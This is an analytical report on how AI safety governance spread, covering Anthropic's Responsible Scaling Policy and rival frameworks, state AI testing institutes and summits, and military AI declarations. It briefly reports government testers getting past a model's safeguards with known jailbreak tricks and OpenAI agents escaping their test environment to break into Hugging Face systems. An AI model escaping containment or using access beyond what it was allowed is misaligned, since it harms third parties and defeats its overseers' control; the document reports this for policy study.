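Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It consists largely of conditional commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability, then the company must have certain safeguards in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. In practice, Anthropic has handled this threshold as follows:

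1. The policy determined when to test. From October 2024, staff had to make a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than its predecessor, or after six months of improvements to an existing one.
2. Staff tested the model's knowledge of biology. Claude models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic (2026) can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a trial of laboratory work, which gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were available before it ended.
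3. Managers had to decide without a clear answer. They acted as if the relevant models had crossed the threshold, and in May 2025 applied a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.
4. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous content. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft.
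5. Anthropic keeps testing the safeguards. It pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of an internal method that does at least as well as they do.

Under the 2023 policy, if Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would pause the training of more capable models, delay their release, or both.

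### METR's idea and Anthropic's text

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept earlier in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the terms used for the other cases, METR proposed a norm and Anthropic turned it into a standard. This makes Anthropic the leader, but a rival that read METR's proposal could have written a similar document without copying Anthropic.

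Anthropic wanted rivals to copy its practices and hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It expected policies like its own to become voluntary industry standards or to inform laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one way it influenced rivals. He recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

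This is diffusion through competition, except that companies compete for skilled staff rather than for trade or investment. Amodei thinks it works best for the leading company, but a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race on capability as well as on safety. He considers its safety standards far too low to justify this. He questions whether Anthropic's influence does good, but he assumes that rivals respond to what Anthropic does.

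### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed one at the time, according to METR (2024).

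The other signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework or a draft that month. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December (METR, 2025), from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

By then twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments. METR's index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices, and six had not published a safety framework. Those six included France's Mistral AI and three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

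Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after companies had made a promise to governments, several just before the deadline, and then the spread stopped for most of a year. If rivals had mainly been responding to Anthropic's example, so many would have had no reason to respond in the same month.

### What rivals kept and what they changed

The frameworks share a basic structure. Companies name severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, test their models for the relevant capabilities, and tie safeguards to the results. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its "critical capability levels", but both work much like Anthropic's thresholds.

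Some smaller developers replaced the thresholds with simpler measures, according to the many policy versions quoted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Naver, a South Korean company, planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. xAI's main criterion for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. A company can easily check such a number, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

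Anthropic's rivals changed the conditions for stopping more than they changed the tests. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Later that year Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model would add to what competitors' models already posed. Meta at first promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but the 2026 version of its framework allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level.

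Outside review did not spread well either. According to METR, the three earliest frameworks only expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. The trial version of OpenAI's framework promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but the next version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards. The elements that spread best were those a company could apply on its own and that left the final decision to its managers.

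### Chinese versions

China is a good test of localisation, since Chinese companies already had a regulator to satisfy. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that since 2023, providers of generative AI that can influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Among other things, they must show that the models uphold core socialist values. These rules mainly address content and security and do little about catastrophes.

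In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and throughout their use, and to fix weaknesses promptly. A July 2025 update added a commitment to assess misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. The commitments include evaluations but do not set thresholds with consequences fixed in advance, which are the defining feature of a frontier safety framework.

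The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, came much closer in July 2025. Their framework has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on further development or release. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and recommends specific tests. But the two organizations offered it as a model for developers, who don't have to follow it.

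Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. They argue that testing and planned safeguards would fit into the first two phases of China's emergency response system, which officials already use for natural disasters and epidemics. Acharya found something similar in Southeast Asia, where local experts attached a foreign idea to an established practice. So far, though, the Chinese plan is a proposal by researchers, some of whom work at Western universities.

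The idea has continued to gain support among experts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, but the report does not represent their companies' positions.

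Anthropic has little authority over any of this. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and supports American export controls on China, so Chinese companies have little reason to present Anthropic as an example to follow. They can adopt and develop the idea without asking what Anthropic means by it.

### From voluntary policy to law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI regulation in the EU, California and New York. The laws adopted the form of these frameworks more than their content.

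The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show this another way. Signatories write a framework that defines tiers of risk by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and signatories have to estimate when their models will reach it. The code also asks them to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, by criteria they define themselves.

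California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model crosses thresholds that they choose themselves. They must also report incidents within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar framework requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315.

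These laws reduce the leader's control over its own framework. Companies could once change their frameworks whenever they liked, but a large developer in California that makes a material change must now publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Signatories of the EU code must send an update and a changelog to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days.

Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties, but it still adjusts that document to match its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In July 2026, it revised the framework's threshold for automated research to agree with version 3.4 of the policy. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework.

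The law can also weaken a voluntary rule. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. The new schedule matches the minimum in the EU code, which requires an assessment at least once every twelve months.

### Who decides what is adequate?

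At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from the company's management, has had some power to check them since April 2026, when version 3.2 of its policy let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Other companies also interpret their own frameworks. METR, which proposed the idea of such frameworks, tells readers of its index that listing a framework is not an endorsement.

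Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that it is dangerous for companies to write, apply and enforce the frameworks that should constrain their own decisions. They compare this to the American aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing employees to certify parts of the 737 MAX, before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. In their account, an organisation can drift towards an accident even if nobody acts in bad faith and staff complete every safety procedure, because each release that passes without disaster makes the next one easier to justify.

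The comparison has limits, since the 737 MAX had a public regulator that failed, while most AI developers have had none. The AI Office is beginning to act as a regulator in Europe. It receives the signatories' frameworks and can question whether they satisfy the AI Act. California's law gives officials less to judge, because a company complies by publishing a framework with the required contents and following it.

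In its policy, Anthropic also recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic would thus give up authority over what the standard means in return for having competitors bound by it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in steps:

| Version of the policy | What Anthropic would do if safeguards were not ready |
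|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training of more capable models, delay their release, or both |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Act promptly to reduce the risk, if necessary with quicker measures that give the same assurance, and pause training where security was insufficient for a more capable model |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
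| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clarification that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |

Version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If some competitors are careless and close behind, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait.

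Anthropic justifies the change mainly as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also found that its thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk it hoped for. The evidence on biological weapons was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

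The usual reply is that a pledge matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it removed the pledge before anyone could see whether keeping it would cause harm or persuade others to stop too. Barkett and colleagues' argument about drift raises a further worry, that the weaker policy will become the starting point for the next revision.

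Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments. But he points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than many readers thought.

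Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it concerns a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These duties make up for the lost pledge only if publicity restrains a company as well as a fixed rule does.

Anthropic weakened its standard because too few others had copied the demanding parts, and that reason is what matters for the erosion argument. If every major developer and government had adopted the pledge to pause, Anthropic's main reason for dropping it would have disappeared.

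### Did others follow the retreat?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their clauses about competitors in 2025, before version 3.0, so they could not have been following it. On this point Anthropic moved towards its rivals. There is no direct evidence that it copied them, and given the warning Karnofsky mentions, OpenAI might equally have taken the idea from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

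Revisions published in 2026 weakened some commitments and strengthened others. Meta replaced its "do not release" rule, and xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general judgement about acceptable risk. But Google DeepMind's revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. None of this shows that a company weakened its framework because Anthropic had.

California and New York had passed their laws before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and neither law required a promise to pause, so legislators had little in the new version to follow. The EU code still asks signatories to determine that a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed.

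Anthropic also slowed down without the pledge. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic's policy had stopped requiring such steps nine months earlier, so a policy is a poor guide to how a company will act. It is too early to tell whether rivals will also pause.

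### A pledge that OpenAI matched

Two months before that pause, Anthropic had more visible success with another commitment. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

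This is clearer evidence of influence than the similarity between the early frameworks, because Altman responded publicly to a specific proposal within days. The commitment also concerned outside review, one of the elements companies had been slowest to adopt.

But OpenAI had its own reasons to accept. In July its AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI was under pressure to show that outsiders could check its work. A pledge also requires little of a company until evaluators arrive. By November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and that an accord between the White House and leading AI companies recommended similar steps. If OpenAI gives its evaluators less access, or does not let them publish what they find, it will have adopted the practice mostly in name.

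### Changes that companies do not announce

Rivals and legislators can follow a leader's changes only if they notice them. Zhu measured how easy such changes are to notice. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one. For each commitment, he recorded whether the company had changed it in a way that mattered, for example by narrowing its scope or by turning "will" into "may". He then checked whether a reader of the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

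For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account. These accounts failed to identify 64% of the 392 changes that mattered. They omitted 30%, and for another 34% they mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without explaining how it had changed. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Companies weakened 75% of the existing commitments they changed, counting those they removed or moved to another document as weakened. The share falls to just under half when 173 new commitments are included among the changes.

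Companies also appeared to be vaguer about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. They usually indicated where they had weakened something, but were vague about what they had done. Their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The shares not mentioned at all were similar, at 33% and 30%.

Anthropic's record of disclosing changes to its policy is mixed. It is the only company to publish redlines, which mark every change in the text, and has done so for five of its seven most recent revisions in Zhu's corpus. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, and its account of that version did not identify 58 of the 86 changes that mattered. Anthropic announced that it was relaxing its unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it was dropping a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

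Zhu acknowledges a serious weakness in the study. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements himself. No other person coded the commitments independently. Claude is also made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, although the overall rates changed by only a few percentage points.

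A rival with a policy team can compare two versions of a safety policy line by line, so vague accounts of the changes probably don't keep OpenAI from noticing what Anthropic does. They are a greater obstacle for legislators, journalists and smaller developers. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction, since a general justification satisfies the current rules.

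### Influence, shared advisers or common pressure

Similar frameworks could come from companies copying Anthropic, from the same people advising several companies, or from governments asking all of them for the same thing.

Anthropic says it influenced the first two followers, and the timing supports this, particularly for OpenAI. It also notes that some companies later introduced classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. This is more specific evidence of influence than a shared framework structure, but Anthropic is judging its own success, and companies facing the same danger might well choose the same defence independently.

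Shared advisers are probably part of the explanation. METR promoted the concept before any company adopted it, and Karnofsky wrote about "if-then commitments" for the whole industry before he joined Anthropic. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The World Internet Conference report had a co-leader from Cambridge University and contributors from SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses company frameworks. Ideas can spread through such a network without any company treating another as its authority.

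Government pressure best explains why later companies adopted safety frameworks. In October 2023 Britain published a list of processes that such frameworks should contain, and the deadline after the Seoul summit prompted most of the remaining companies to publish theirs. Regulation has since begun to affect the frameworks' wording. In June 2026 xAI's framework included "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term from the EU code rather than from Anthropic's policy.

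The explanations overlap because governments asked for something companies had already shown they could produce. A developer that wrote its framework for the Seoul deadline may therefore have got the idea indirectly from Anthropic, even if it never read Anthropic's policy. American antitrust ideas similarly reached many countries through European law.

### Company frameworks on the four measures

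Anthropic's policy has spread widely, even though nobody had to copy it. By December 2025, eleven other companies had published safety frameworks. The EU and two American states ask for them, and a Chinese research institute has written its own version. But METR can claim much of the credit for the idea, and the pledge to pause spread far less than thresholds and tests did.

The direct-source share is probably highest among the earliest adopters and lower among those that responded to the Seoul commitments. It will probably fall further as companies write their frameworks to satisfy regulators.

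Other companies have not consistently followed Anthropic's later changes. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but no company clearly imitated Anthropic's retreat from pausing. Two rivals had reached a similar position earlier. Anthropic's policy now also commits it to making a significant effort to match any competitor that introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost.

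Each company interprets its own safety framework, and in Europe the AI Office increasingly has a say. Anthropic did not lose authority over how other companies interpret their frameworks when they copied it, because it never had that authority. A private company had no means of acquiring it, and Anthropic has been asking governments to take on the task.

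## State AI testing institutes and the AI summits

A government that wants to check a company's safety claims needs people who can test AI models themselves. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a state institute to do this testing. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first international summit on the risks of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park. Other governments have since opened institutes and hosted summits of their own. Britain keeps its institute when another country, such as Canada, opens one. But it had to give up the host's role before anyone else could take it, because only one or two countries can host a summit at a time.

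### How an institute tests a model

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI models, often before release, but only if developers agree. It cannot demand access to a model or block one. Its staff measure dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and try to get past the model's safeguards. They tell the developer what they find so that it can fix weaknesses before the public gets the model.

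In the autumn of 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. AISI measured hacking skill with 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 its own. In a typical challenge, the model must exploit a hidden weakness in a simulated computer system to find a secret string of text, which is easy to score as right or wrong. The private challenges matter because a model may have seen solutions to the public ones during training. Claude solved 90% of the tasks that AISI rated as suitable for a technically minded non-expert, but only 36% of those for an apprentice in cybersecurity. Both institutes also tried publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards, and most of them worked.

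Such tests can easily underestimate a model, because its score depends on the tools it has, the number of attempts and the wording of the instructions. Two competent institutes may therefore report different results for the same model, which gives them a reason to agree on methods.

### From one institute to a network

The United States announced its own institute on 1 November 2023, less than a week after Sunak's announcement. American officials may have planned it independently, so the timing is weak evidence of copying. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May, and South Korea and Canada in November. The EU gave the task to its AI Office, which can demand information that AISI has to ask for. Singapore gave it to an existing university research centre. India and China later set up bodies with a similar purpose.

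*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed eleven prospective members of an international network, including Germany and Italy. The network had ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. They included Kenya, but not Germany or Italy. The United States was the first chair, so an early adopter, rather than Britain, held the central position in the network.

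Members ran three joint testing exercises in the network's first year:

- In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. They learned that small differences in set-up could change the scores.
- The second covered ten languages, from English to Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards did not work equally well in all of them, and an AI model used to grade the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders.
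- The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on how to test agents, because few methods existed.

The exercises thus revealed more about the tests than about the models. They also influenced what the network did next. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed on several principles, including that evaluators should define their objective in advance, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and consider different languages. Members did not agree on how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities or how flexible a standard report template should be.

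In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, written mainly for independent evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how to choose tests, keep results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. Three adopters wrote separate papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute covered how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it, Canada's covered what evaluators should keep secret, and France's covered what to test first when money and time are short.

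### Dropping the word "safety"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not address bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

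The international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's changing priorities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in May 2026 a group of about 280 organisations that advises the American centre dropped the word too. The centre has since changed its own name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting President Trump's preferred term for AI.

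Britain changed its institute first, but a new administration with different aims explains the American changes better than the British example does. Britain narrowed the range of risks its institute studies, while the United States gave its centre a commercial purpose as well. In March 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, listed five areas of focus (NIST 2026). Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, a third was tracking competition with China, and only the other two concerned security. Singapore's and Canada's institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026.

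### Five summits and five agendas

| Summit | Host | Main theme | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Severe risks from the most advanced models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None of the governments taking part |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU a statement by ministers | China, which attended the ministers' meeting |
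| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Development and wider access to AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | None of the leading AI powers |
| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | | |

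The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. The hosts in Seoul gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety, but sixteen companies also made safety commitments there, which led most of them to publish frameworks. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Indian hosts emphasised what poorer countries could gain from AI. Military uses have a separate series of summits.

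Switzerland wanted to host a summit to gain influence. In June 2025 BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, wrote that hosting would let the country help shape the debate and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. When President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, he also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives more general official priorities, which are to use AI for prosperity and to ensure that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The United Arab Emirates plans to host in 2028.

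The summits' agendas changed partly because the hosts changed. Governments almost everywhere also became more interested in growth and competitiveness, and the American position changed when Trump replaced Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. A second British summit in 2025 would probably also have given more time to investment than Bletchley did. Even so, Britain had clearly lost control of the agenda. Fifteen months after founding the series at Bletchley, it refused to sign the Paris declaration because, it said, the text contained too little about global governance and national security.

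Britain did lose its central place in the AI summits when other countries copied it, but it had intended this. South Korea and France agreed at Bletchley to host the next two meetings. A summit series that always met in Britain would have been a British conference, and other governments would have had less reason to send their leaders.

### Agenda control and technical authority

The host of an AI summit decides what governments discuss for two days. Hosting does not give a country the ability to test what a model can do, which requires skilled staff, access to models, and methods that other evaluators trust. Britain gave up the host's role but kept its institute, so the influence that comes from testing can be observed separately from the influence that comes from hosting.

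Belfield expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate the testing of advanced models. The gaps between summits have instead grown, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between New Delhi and Geneva. The network has held its recent technical meetings alongside machine learning conferences, in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, though it also arranged to meet at the New Delhi summit. Testing therefore depends less than it did on the summits and on who hosts them.

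Britain also kept a technical role in the summits. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on AI risks from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and AISI has provided the staff who coordinate it. Later hosts could change the theme, but delegates still received a report on risks.

### Who has technical authority now?

Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025. In this role it has no power over the other members, but it can organise the writing of their guidance. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which evaluators in other countries use.

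Britain's AISI has far more money than the American centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. The ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million a year for the American centre, including part of a loan, while Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress provides. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

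Developers' own documents show the same pattern. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found.

Two cards are a small sample, and they may understate what the Americans found. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and it could test in classified settings. The centre therefore had good access to models and may have reported some weaknesses only in confidence, but secret results cannot persuade anyone outside the government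 that its work is sound.

The centre has published none of its model assessments since June 2026, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped it. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job, partly because he came from Anthropic, and his successor left after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear officials will alter or suppress its findings.

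The United States still has considerable influence over testing methods. The network's 2026 guide draws mainly on a NIST publication about evaluating AI. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on new draft guidance about uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The centre has stopped publishing its results, but it still helps write the methods that others use.

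The US government also has more power than Britain over what happens to a model after testing. In 2026 it placed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the American centre had little part in these decisions, which shows that power over developers and expertise in testing are separate even within one government. AISI has much of the expertise but no power over developers. Most of the models it tests are American, and if the US government told companies to stop sharing them before release, AISI would lose the access its reputation depends on.

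Being copied has not weakened Britain's technical position so far. The United States was the adopter best placed to overtake it, because it had the leading developers on its territory and chaired the network. It fell behind because its government gave its centre little money and restricted what the centre could publish. Singapore has gained more from copying Britain. It led part of the third joint exercise, and in 2025 and 2026 it hosted meetings at which Chinese, American and European researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety. Singapore's gains have not visibly weakened Britain, since the few institutes have more to test than they can manage.

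### Institutes and summits on the four measures

AI testing institutes have spread widely. The network has nine other members, and India and China have similar bodies outside it. The ability to test has spread less. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation. A government that has announced an institute may still need years to hire people who can test an advanced model.

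The share of later adopters that drew directly on Britain's institute is hard to establish, because the British and American institutes appeared within a week of each other and adopters could study both. No one disputes that Britain started the summit series, but each new host now takes over from the previous one and has little need to consult Britain.

Other countries have not simply followed Britain's later changes. The United States and the network also dropped "safety" from their names, but the United States did so for different reasons, and Singapore and Canada kept the word. France's institute had "security" in its name from its founding, two weeks before Britain adopted the word.

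No institute has formal authority over what counts as a sound test. The network's members agree on guidance, which evaluators are free to ignore. AISI still has more say than any other member, because it coordinates the drafting and developers publish its findings. The Chinese institutes have no formal part in that drafting, although China signed the declaration at Bletchley.

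## Responsible use of military AI: the American declaration and its followers

The AI summits that began at Bletchley left military uses to other meetings, and Britain never led those. The United States had the best claim to lead them. It issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, when hardly any government had one, and in 2023 it invited all states to endorse a declaration on military AI. Nearly fifty had endorsed it by the end of that year. But in 2026 the United States refused to sign a similar text that many of its allies accepted, and it voted against a United Nations (UN) resolution that 163 states supported.

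### Judgment or control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without intervention by a human operator. Some missile defences on warships have been able to do this for decades, because an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to react. The US Department of Defense sets its rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, considers the 2012 version groundbreaking simply because it established policies for testing and using autonomous weapons.

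The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires realistic testing and training for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before the forces develop or field them. The directive's best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase had been a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks.

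Many other governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Judgment is a decision that a commander can make before the weapon is launched, while control is a continuing ability to limit what the weapon does. A captain who switches a ship's missile defence to automatic, so that nobody approves the individual shots, has exercised judgment about the threat and the surroundings. His control depends on whether he can predict what the system will fire at and stop it in time.

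The adjectives differ too. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, so very little human involvement might be enough in some situations, whereas "meaningful" implies one, even if its supporters disagree about where it lies. The Directive also regulates design more than conduct, so a weapon that allows a commander to exercise judgment meets its requirement for human judgment even if a particular commander exercises none.

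American officials have a reasonable argument for their wording. A missile that recognises tanks by itself may hit the commander's intended target more reliably than one steered by a nervous operator, so more manual control doesn't always carry out human intentions better. But the phrase's flexibility makes it hard to violate. The academic blog Duck of Minerva (2012) doubted that the phrase was as clear-cut as the Pentagon suggested, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed an opportunity to clarify it.

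The choice of words would matter most if either phrase entered a treaty. A drone that searches a large area for hours after losing contact with its operator might be lawful under the American phrase and unlawful under the other.

### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its declaration in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states to join us" in implementing norms for military AI, as the IET, a British engineering institution, reported. The final version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, followed in November 2023. It covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons, and its ten measures include these commitments:

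- States should use legal reviews or similar steps to ensure that their use of military AI complies with international law.
- Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons.
- States should train personnel to understand a system's limits, so that they don't trust its output too readily.
- They should test systems for well-defined uses throughout the systems' lives.
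- They should be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by deactivating the system.

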